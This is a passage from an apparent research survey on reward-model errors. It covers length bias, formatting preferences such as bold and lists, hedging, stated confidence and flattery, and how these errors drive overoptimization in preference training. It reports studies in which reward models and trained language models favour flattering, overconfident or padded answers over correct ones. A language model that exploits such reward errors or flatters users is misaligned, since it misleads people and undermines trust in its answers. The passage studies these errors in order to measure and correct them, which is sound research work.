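Length can also affect how widely a reward model's errors vary, even if the average error is the same at every length. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero for both short and long responses, but have a standard deviation of 1 for short ones and 2 for long ones. A long response is then about 50 times as likely as a short one to be overrated by more than 3 points. Selecting the highest scores would therefore favour long responses, although the reward model does not overrate them on average.

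The GSM8K results do not fully separate these possibilities. If score differences are roughly normal, Skywork-Qwen-8B's fall from 84.9% to 71.0% could mean that the average advantage of correct answers shrank by almost half, or that the differences became 1.9 times as variable. Greater variability can only pull accuracy toward 50%, so it cannot explain DeBERTa's rise to 83.7%, but it could in principle explain the newer models' losses. A lower average score for verbose answers seems more likely, because removing a single length-related direction from the models' internal activations restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

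Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, studied how response length affects the ability to detect mistakes. Their main benchmark is poorly suited to isolating the effect of length, because the preferred responses are longer on average in all five categories (3,208 tokens against 2,741 overall), so a reward model that simply favoured long answers would score higher. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also supplied the labels for most categories, so any preference these judges have for longer responses would be counted as a difference in quality.

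A separate test avoids both problems. Huang and colleagues took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made a flawed copy of each response by inserting false statements or harmful content, and a sound copy by inserting similar but accurate or harmless text in the same places. They made one insertion per 1,000 tokens, so longer responses did not dilute the flaws. Because the two copies are similar in length, a general preference for long or short responses largely cancels out, and accuracy depends on whether the reward model detects the flaws.

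They tested two models on 7,200 such pairs. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that writes out its verdict, did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses grew longer. It was also more likely to miss flaws in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. An earlier Skywork reward model, which outputs a score directly, was less affected by length, but its accuracy depended strongly on where the flaw was and was higher when the flaw came near the end.

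When a judge misses a false statement, it gives the flawed response about the same score as the correct version, although the flawed response has a lower true reward. The flawed response's error, meaning its score minus its true reward, is therefore higher by about the difference in true reward. The error then depends on true reward, which violates the assumption that the two are independent. For GPT-4o, this problem gets worse as responses get longer.

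The Skywork model's accuracy held up fairly well when both responses were long, whereas its successors lost accuracy on the GSM8K test when only the correct response was long. This pattern fits a penalty on length better than a failure to recognise correctness in long text. The comparison is loose because the models, the lengths and the kinds of mistake differ.

Comparing one model of each type is not enough to show that the type explains the difference. A training experiment by Huang and colleagues adds some support. They divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both types of model on each group. The models that output a score performed about equally well whichever group they had trained on, while those that write out a verdict tended to do better after training on longer responses.

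### Whether length bias is one general law

Four of the five reward models in the GSM8K test did not overrate long answers. Some researchers already define length bias as a preference in either direction. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), which evaluates reward models on several bias benchmarks, one benchmark's length category covers a preference for either longer or shorter responses, independent of quality.

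A more careful rule might be that reward models overrate length unless their developers correct for it, and that corrections tend to go too far. Fein and colleagues' results fit this rule, but DeBERTa is their only example of an uncorrected model. The rule also doesn't predict how far corrections overshoot. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet their losses ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the base model also seems to matter.

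Even for a single reward model, whether scores rise or fall with length can depend on the responses. The AllenAI model's scores correlated positively with length across RewardBench2, slightly negatively among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and slightly positively among responses to the same GSM8K question. The model also penalised padding heavily in the controlled test. Lamparth and colleagues say more generally that reliance on a feature depends on the set of responses as well as on the reward model.

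Length affected how often each of the five models ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A theory of overoptimization can therefore include a length term, but it cannot fix the sign in advance. An average over models would not be a safe substitute, because the five differences in the GSM8K test average −4.8 points. That suggests a mild penalty on verbosity, which would be badly wrong for DeBERTa and would understate the AllenAI model's penalty by a factor of five. The term has to be estimated for each reward model, on responses to the same prompt and over the range of lengths that the optimized policy might produce.

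## Evidence that the error follows lists, hedging and confident tone

Formatting is easier to test than length, because an experimenter can remove bold type or an emoji without changing the answer's wording. Any difference in score then comes from the formatting, but the experimenter must still decide whether the formatting made the answer better. Hedges and statements of confidence allow a similar test.

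### Bold, lists, emoji and exclamation marks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had seven language models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each kind of formatting, they selected 200 responses that used it and made a copy of each without it. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model favoured the formatted version, counting ties as half. A model with no preference would score about 50%, plus or minus about 7 points by chance.

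| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

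The first three models judge responses in pairs, and the other four score each response separately. Six of the seven favour bold, most of them almost every time. Five favour lists, and the other two are indifferent to them. The direction of the bias on emoji and exclamation marks varies between models. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as free of bias on both, but its 15% win rate for emoji means that it penalises them. OffsetBias, which NCSOFT developed to correct FsfairX's biases, favours bold less often than FsfairX does but favours lists more often. Zhang and colleagues point out that its debiasing data did not address formatting.

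These win rates measure how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response with a given feature, but not how much higher that score is. If a reward model added a hundredth of a point for bold, the bold version would win every matched pair, but the bonus would rarely change the ranking of responses that differ in quality.

### How much style weighs against correctness

RM-Bench, on which Shinoda and colleagues found large drops, shows the size of the error more clearly. It pairs a correct response with a subtly incorrect one. The correct response is more stylish in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the incorrect response is more stylish in hard pairs. In their tests, the 70-billion-parameter INF model scored 92.8% on easy pairs, 79.7% on normal pairs and 52.4% on hard pairs.

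If score differences are roughly normally distributed and equally variable across the easy, normal and hard pairs, the easy and hard results are enough to compare the effects of style and correctness. The difference in style moves the score 0.92 times as far as the difference in correctness for INF, 1.01 times as far for FsfairX and 1.22 times as far for the small GRM model. The same calculation predicts accuracies of 78%, 72% and 69% on the normal pairs. The measured values are 80%, 76% and 71%, so the assumption is roughly right. For these three models, style affects the score about as much as avoiding a subtle mistake does. Gross mistakes would presumably lower the score more, and style in this benchmark includes length.

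The result extends beyond those three models. *RM-Bench* (2024) evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) tested five models on the hard pairs and found accuracies from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. The best was a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which suggests only modest progress.

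The same five models did worse on a second test set, Arena-StyleConflict, made of Chatbot Arena votes in which style and the voter's choice conflict. Their mean accuracy was 32.8%, and the Skywork model, the best on RM-Bench's hard pairs, scored 22.9%. Random scoring mistakes cannot push accuracy this far below 50%, but the labels may explain some of the shortfall. If some voters click carelessly, selecting votes against the more stylish answer raises the share of careless votes, and a reward model that disagrees with those has made no error. RM-Bench does not have this problem, since its labels depend on correctness.

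*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a broader benchmark that alters responses to introduce 12 kinds of bias and measures a judge's susceptibility to each. Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models had an average susceptibility of 11.4%, rising to more than 20% for the worst type of bias. Their accuracies on the unaltered pairs were 80.3% and 83.0%. The paper concludes that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain highly susceptible to several biases. The five models in *BiasReducer* averaged 67.0% on this benchmark.

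### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They gave each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". By their standard, a good reward model ranks the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, then the hedged wrong answer, and the direct wrong answer last.

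None of the five models followed it. All of them preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, because the models often ranked a wrong answer above it. They favoured directness whether or not they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

Part of this behaviour is correct by the standard Fein and colleagues set. A correct answer serves readers better without a needless disclaimer, so a reward model should score the version without one higher. The same preference is an error when the answer is wrong, because the hedge would have warned the reader.

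This matters for the noise model because a penalty that is the same for every response still produces an error that varies with true reward. Suppose a hedge always lowers the score by one point, but lowers the true value of a correct answer by half a point and raises that of a wrong answer by half a point. The hedge then changes the error by −0.5 on correct answers and by −1.5 on wrong ones.

### Stated confidence

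In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how explicit statements of confidence affect reward model scores. They took pairs from RewardBench, added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses. High scores were random integers from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. The models they tested included ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the resulting change in a response's probability serves as its score.

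Given two copies of the same response with different confidence numbers, both models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the response was the good or the bad one in its RewardBench pair. When Leng and colleagues put a low number on the good response and a high number on the bad one, the models chose the bad response much more often than they had without the numbers. A third reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, also favoured high confidence on bad responses.

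Reward models have little chance to learn this preference directly because, as Leng and colleagues note, their training data generally contain no such confidence lines. The models must be generalising from something else, which could be a preference for assertive wording or merely for high numbers. Fein and colleagues found that some models favour particular numbers on a rating scale, so they replaced the numbers with the words "low", "medium" and "high".

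For each question, Fein and colleagues recorded which of the three words gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the reward model ranked that answer first among the options. In a well-calibrated model, the two should correlate. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa.

A low correlation can mean that a model favours "high" whether or not the answer is correct, or that it is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues think the second explanation fits DeBERTa. The first fits Skywork-Qwen-8B better, because removing the directions in its activations that track stated confidence doubled its correlation.

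Leng and colleagues also looked for the effect in language models after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, two models gave varied confidence scores before this training and almost only high ones afterward. In their own experiments, training Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

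Their results for an existing Mistral model trained with DPO are less clear. Across six datasets and two prompting methods, its calibration error was higher than the starting model's in six comparisons and lower in the other six. Preference training therefore does not always make a model more overconfident, even if reward models favour confidence.

### The style of particular language models

A reward model might also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses from 24 language models to real users' prompts. They computed the per-byte probability of each response under ten other models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then subtracted from each model's figure the median for the rest of the panel. The result is high when a response is more probable under one model than is typical for the others. Subtracting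 the median removes the effect of text that is easy to predict under every model.

All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some of the language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance in the ranks of the scores.

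The newer reward models were no better than DeBERTa here. Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is preference data in which a few model families are heavily represented. However, like the pooled length correlations, these results may reflect better answers or higher-scoring prompts, so the evidence for an error is weaker than for bold or hedging, where the experimenters changed the feature and held the answer fixed.

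### What people prefer in the same pairs

Most of these tests assume that the feature adds nothing to a response. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead had people judge pairs of responses. They used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs that differed in length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was treated as the better response. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

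Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice. But the features differed greatly:

- **Lists:** The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about equally often. They disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the least of any feature.
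- **Length:** The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, with substantial disagreement.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** The models favoured both much more often than people did, and disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs.
- **Agreement with the user:** The models' overall rate was close to the human one, yet they disagreed with people on about 40% of pairs.

In the result for agreement, people chose the flattering version about half the time. A model that also chose it half the time, but independently of people's choices, would disagree with them on 50% of pairs. Its average bias would be zero, but its error on individual responses would be large, so equal rates are not enough to show that a model is accurate.

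Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Flattery also misleads reward models on questions with a known correct answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the user's answer in 24% of cases, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

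The human comparison uses only a hundred pairs per feature, and some noise in the majority of three votes inflates the disagreement. Even with double rewriting, lengthening can add content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the original sentence lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer version adds that 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day may lower cortisol.

### Where the preferences come from

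The simplest explanation is that reward models reproduce an imbalance in their training data. Zhang and colleagues counted formatting features in the preferred and rejected responses of several preference datasets, including the 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX. Those counts can be compared with FsfairX's choices in the matched pairs. The last two features are web links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure".

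| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | FsfairX favours the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

FsfairX favours the four features that are more common in preferred responses and penalises the two that are less common. The higher the ratio of the first column to the second, the more often FsfairX favours the feature, apart from bold and lists, whose ratios are almost equal. Some of these imbalances are tiny, such as the half a percentage point difference for exclamation marks.

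The explanation fits Zephyr less well. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Bold is slightly more common in the dataset's preferred responses and exclamation marks are slightly less common, but Zephyr penalises bold and favours exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's preferences consistent with its training data, but their own counts do not support this for exclamation marks.

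The imbalance in the data starts with the labellers. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred responses contained bold, against 4.5% of the rejected ones. In GPT-4's judgements for AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold and lists, GPT-4 more strongly. However, the two datasets contain different responses, and models that use more bold may also write better answers. The imbalance was smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had to rate helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. Yet a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings still favoured bold in 89.0% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%.

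A reward model can turn a slight imbalance in labellers' choices into a near-unanimous preference because it does not reproduce their inconsistency. In a sample of the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses used a list, labellers chose that response 65.5% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equal, a Bradley-Terry model that fitted this rate exactly would give lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, and so would score the list version higher in every pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in the data, and some of that amplification comes just from turning votes into a fixed score. The bonus is still modest, since it implies that a person would choose the response without a list about one time in three.

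Zhang and colleagues also created the bias deliberately. They removed every pair containing bold or lists from their UltraFeedback data and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. It favoured lists in 51.0% of matched pairs and bold in 57.5%. They then added a small number of pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the preferred one had the formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
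|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest set in the table has at most about 500 pairs. These pairs have an unusually strong effect because the two responses differ only in formatting, so training can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the formatting. An ordinary pair that contains bold usually differs in other ways too, and would teach the model less about bold.

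The bias carried over to the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with these reward models. They first used DPO on Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of bold and lists. Its use of both increased with all four reward models they tried, including the baseline. The reward model with extra bold pairs in its training data increased the use of bold further.

In a second experiment, they started from a model with lighter formatting and used a reward model biased toward bold and lists. DPO on a fixed set of responses to 60,000 prompts raised the use of both. When they split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the updated model each time, the first round alone had about the same effect as the whole fixed set, and later rounds increased it further. PPO, which also learns from the model's own new responses, exceeded the fixed-set result too. The bias compounds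 because each round gives the reward model more heavily formatted responses to choose from.

### Features that occur together

Stylish responses tend to be longer and to have more paragraphs, bold text and lists, so it is hard to tell which feature a reward model responds to. Shinoda and colleagues measured five features with simple rules. They counted characters for length, blank lines for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold, and exclamation marks, and they calculated the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. They then split the RewardBench pairs by each of the other four features, as they did by length.

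For exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy was 90.8% when the preferred response had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer. The natural conclusion is that FsfairX favours exclamation marks. Yet in the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues it preferred the version without them more than 70% of the time. The likeliest reason for the contradiction is that responses with more exclamation marks are often longer or more heavily formatted, and FsfairX favours length and bold. (For bold itself the comparison is nearly worthless. The accuracies for preferred responses with less bold are all 66.67% or 100%, which fits a group of only three pairs.)

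A regression can give a feature's coefficient the wrong sign if it omits a correlated feature. Measure length L and exclamation marks E in standard deviations, and let the reward model's score be 0.5L − 0.1E. If L and E have a correlation of 0.4, a regression of the score on E alone gives a coefficient of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1. The coefficient is positive even though exclamation marks lower the score, because longer responses tend to have more of them. Including both features recovers the right values here, but omitting any other relevant feature would distort them in the same way. For this reason, the linear reliance of Lamparth and colleagues estimates all listed features jointly, but the estimates still depend on which features are listed.

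People's choices can be confounded in the same way. In the Skywork sample, when only one response had jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when isolated than when mixed with others, as it is in ordinary data. Jargon may accompany expertise in real answers, and a reward model trained on those answers cannot easily separate the two.

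*BiasReducer* ranked seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging, partly by how strongly scores varied with each. The top attributes differed between reward models and between datasets. An error model with a single term for length would absorb some of the effect of lists, bold and confident tone. It would fit as long as these features changed together, but fail once optimization changed one without the others. Lamparth and colleagues saw such a change when they penalised length and the policy's stated confidence went up.

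## The case that some of these preferences are correct

Someone who asks how to treat a burn is better served by an answer that covers cooling, dressing and when to see a doctor than by one that stops at cooling. The fuller answer is longer, and a reward model that scores it higher has made no mistake. Numbered steps may also make it easier to follow. People who hold this position accept that reward models respond to length and layout, but count only part of that response as error. Since U = V + X,

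a feature's effect on the error = its effect on the score − its effect on true reward.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length should not be treated as the cause of a preference, because it is only a surface sign of what a response contains. Fein and colleagues, who found that newer reward models penalise verbosity, take a compatible view. They say a reward model need not be neutral about length, as long as length alone does not make it prefer a wrong answer.

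### What longer answers add

Hu and colleagues split the quality that a judge sees in a response into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it as entropy, and it grows with length. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two, and test this by changing one part at a time.

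In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions under several prompts, then judged each answer against its ordinary one. Repeating the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the judge chose these copies less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers to a prompt asking for thorough detail won more often than they lost. Together, these results show that the judge was not simply rewarding length.

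Twenty-five people who work professionally with language models compared the same kinds of answers. Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten open reward models, including FsfairX.

| GPT-4's answer | People chose it over the ordinary answer | GPT-4 judge chose it over the ordinary answer | Average score from ten reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 1.16 |
| Ordinary | – | – | 3.23 |
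| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 4.09 |

All ten reward models scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest, which matches the order of people's preferences. The order therefore cannot by itself show an error, although Hu and colleagues present it as a sign of length bias. The reward models may still give too much credit for the extra detail. In log-odds, people's penalty on concise answers is 4.5 times their bonus for detailed ones, but in the reward models' average score it is 2.4 times. This is weak evidence, because the average combines ten different scales.

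Extra length also stops helping at some point. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length and had the GPT-4 judge compare them with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The judge chose answers averaging 146 words 20.7% of the time. This rose to 71.2% at 708 words and fell to 67.0% at 913. A reward model that kept adding points for every word would eventually overrate long answers. For people, extra length might stop helping sooner, since they favored detailed answers less strongly than the judge did.

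The decomposition explains what judges prefer, not whether they are right, since Hu and colleagues define quality as whatever the judge favours.

### Questions that call for a longer answer

When GPT-4 judged answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose one that was more than 500 words long, while people chose a much shorter one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the value of length depends on the question. A request that begins "Explain to me like I'm five" needs a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. If they are right, a reward model that ignores length everywhere would misjudge answers to the first kind of question, and one that always rewards length would misjudge answers to the second.

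Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. They tried two existing ways to remove length bias. One balances the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The other, Odin, splits the score into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part. Their own method, ALBM, keeps both parts and learns to weight the length part according to the prompt.

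| Reward model | Agreed with people overall | Failed when people chose the longer answer | Failed when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column length-sensitive and conclude that the debiased models fail where length legitimately matters. But they sorted the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won, without examining the prompts. Any change that weakens a reward model's preference for long answers will raise failures in the third column and lower them in the fourth, even if it removes only bias.

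Overall agreement is better evidence. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and with two other base models. In all five settings, both debiasing methods lowered agreement with people, by between 0.1 and 6.5 percentage points. Length therefore helped to predict which answer people chose. ALBM beat both debiased models in every setting, which suggests that the weight on length should vary with the prompt, but the standard model was still the most accurate in three of the five. (Small differences deserve little weight. The failure rates in the table imply that the longer answer won anywhere from 50% to 61% of pairs, depending on the row, when every row should give the same share.)

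Length may have helped predict the labels because it is a sign of a better answer, or because the labellers share the bias that debiasing removes. We cannot tell which explanation is right using labels from the same people.

### Holding style constant in human votes

Chatbot Arena offers far more human votes and a way to adjust them for style. Its standard ranking gives each language model a strength β, so that the log-odds of model A beating model B are β_A − β_B. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists:

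log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ · (difference in style).

The length difference is the gap in tokens divided by the two answers' combined length. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The regression estimates γ and the strengths together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. Length had the largest effect of the four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a separate ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

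These regressions show that style predicts votes among models of a given strength, but not why. Li and colleagues point out that a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step may produce an answer that is both longer and better. The regression attributes some of that improvement to length, so a model whose advantage lies in such explanations loses more of its rating than it should. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and propose randomised trials.

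*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to an automatic judge. It fits a model that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other variables, then sets the length difference to zero to estimate which response the judge would prefer if both were equally long. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of language models from 0.94 to 0.98.

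Yet the same correction performed badly in Hu and colleagues' human study. It gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, but people chose them only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 had shortened those answers by leaving things out, and people disliked the omissions. Setting the length difference to zero credited the answers with content they lacked. Both results can be correct, because Hu and colleagues changed length and content together, while models' answers also differ in length for reasons unrelated to content.

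### When a feature counts as spurious

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal test for whether a feature matters to true reward. Fix a set of responses and a list of features. A feature is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other listed features are known, the average true reward does not depend on it:

E[V | prompt, other features, this feature] = E[V | prompt, other features].

Otherwise, the feature is structurally relevant. The definition uses only V, so a feature's classification does not depend on how any reward model scores it.

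Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose true reward depends only on the number of correct facts, and longer responses usually contain more of them. If length is the only feature on the list, it is relevant, since longer responses are better on average. If the list also includes the number of correct facts, length is spurious, because it provides no further information about true reward.

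The test also needs responses that match on the other features but differ on the one in question. If the prompt and the other features fully determine a feature, it trivially counts as spurious because no such responses exist. Lamparth and colleagues give exclamation marks as an example of a feature partly determined by length. A very short response has room for only a few, so it may be impossible to test the effect of having many at that length.

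They expect length to count as relevant in most cases. Length can improve an answer directly by making it more comprehensive, and it is also tied to hedging and flattery. But a reward model can still give a relevant feature too much credit. The definition has only two categories and does not measure how much of that credit is excessive.

Preference data cannot show whether a feature improves responses or voters are merely biased toward it. Suppose that, with everything else equal, each standard deviation of extra length raises crowd voters' log-odds of choosing a response by 0.2. The extra length might improve the response by 0.2, or it might add nothing and the voters might have a bias worth 0.2. In both cases, they would choose a response that is one standard deviation longer 55% of the time, so more votes would not distinguish between the two explanations.

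Reward models also cannot easily separate correlated features, such as length and factual content. Developers can address this by collecting more varied pairs, including some with long responses that contain few facts. Removing the voters' own bias, however, requires evidence from outside the votes, such as verified answers or more careful judges.

### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual rewriting uses a language model to create pairs of responses that differ in one feature but keep the same content. The model also makes unintended changes, so Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice in their method, RATE.

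A single rewrite biases the estimate of a feature's effect on the score. Let τ be the true effect and r the effect of unintended changes, such as corrected typos. If the original response has the feature and the rewrite removes it, the original's score minus the rewrite's is τ − r, because only the rewrite has the corrections. If the rewrite adds the feature instead, the rewrite's score minus the original's is τ + r. The biases can cancel in an average over both kinds of original, but not if one kind has more typos to correct. Rewriting twice puts the corrections into both versions, so their scores differ by (τ + r) − r = τ.

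Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, and would wrongly imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives the correct effect of zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

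For length, r may still differ between the two directions, and the instruction to the rewriting model also matters. "Make this longer" could produce repetition or useful detail, and Hu and colleagues found that the GPT-4 judge penalised repetition and rewarded useful detail. An estimate of "the effect of length" therefore applies to a particular way of making text longer. For this reason, Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build training pairs that separate content quality from verbosity.

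The effect can also depend on the starting response. Reber and colleagues found that the average effect among responses that already have a feature can differ substantially from the average among those that lack it. A reward model might score a one-line answer higher when it is lengthened, but not score an essay higher for its extra length. Averaging the two effects could hide an error that matters for a policy that already writes essays.

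Even a perfect rewrite shows only the effect on the score U. Estimating the error also requires measuring the effect on true reward V, which means evaluating the same pairs using human judgments or some other trusted standard, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

### How much of the effect is error

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a test finds that one standard deviation of extra length raises a response's score by 0.5, and that crowd voters value the same change at 0.2. The remaining 0.3, or 60% of the reward model's bonus for length, is error. A response two standard deviations longer than another would score one point more, but only 0.4 of that would be justified.

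The subtraction is valid only if the score and the votes are in the same units. Suppose that correcting a factual mistake adds 1.0 to the score but 0.4 to the voters' log-odds. One standard deviation of length then has half the effect of correcting a mistake on both measures, and the gap of 0.3 comes from the difference in scale, not from an extra bias toward length in the reward model. Careless voting can create such a gap, because random clicks shrink every coefficient estimated from the votes. An experimenter should therefore measure the effect of an agreed improvement, such as correcting a mistake, and rescale before subtracting.

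The answer also depends on who sets the standard. Experts who check each claim may find that most of the added text is padding, or they may value details that crowd raters skip.

| Standard for true reward | Value of one standard deviation of length | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd voters | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Experts who find the extra text mostly padding | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Experts who would prefer the shorter version | −0.1 | 0.6 |
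| Experts who need the extra detail | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Careful checking might lower the value judges place on length. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. If they had given factual errors their proper weight, long answers containing them would have lost some of their advantage. But the people in Hu and colleagues' study, who had expertise in language models, still chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, though they were not necessarily experts on the questions.

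Standards differ among both crowds and experts. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which a rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant human labels in the PRISM preference dataset but only 40.8% in one from Chatbot Arena. They also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric. The differences between responses that all three agreed on accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings. Interviews showed that the consistent disagreements came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so the same score could contain a different error for each psychiatrist.

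## What dependence between error and true reward does to the predictions

If a reward model's error is independent of true reward and neither has heavy tails, more optimization should keep improving the responses. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the open reward models they examined, yet Gao and colleagues had seen gold reward fall with further optimization. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice and think dependence between error and true reward explains the decline. They suggest that a policy pushed toward high error may produce features that raise the score but make the responses worse.

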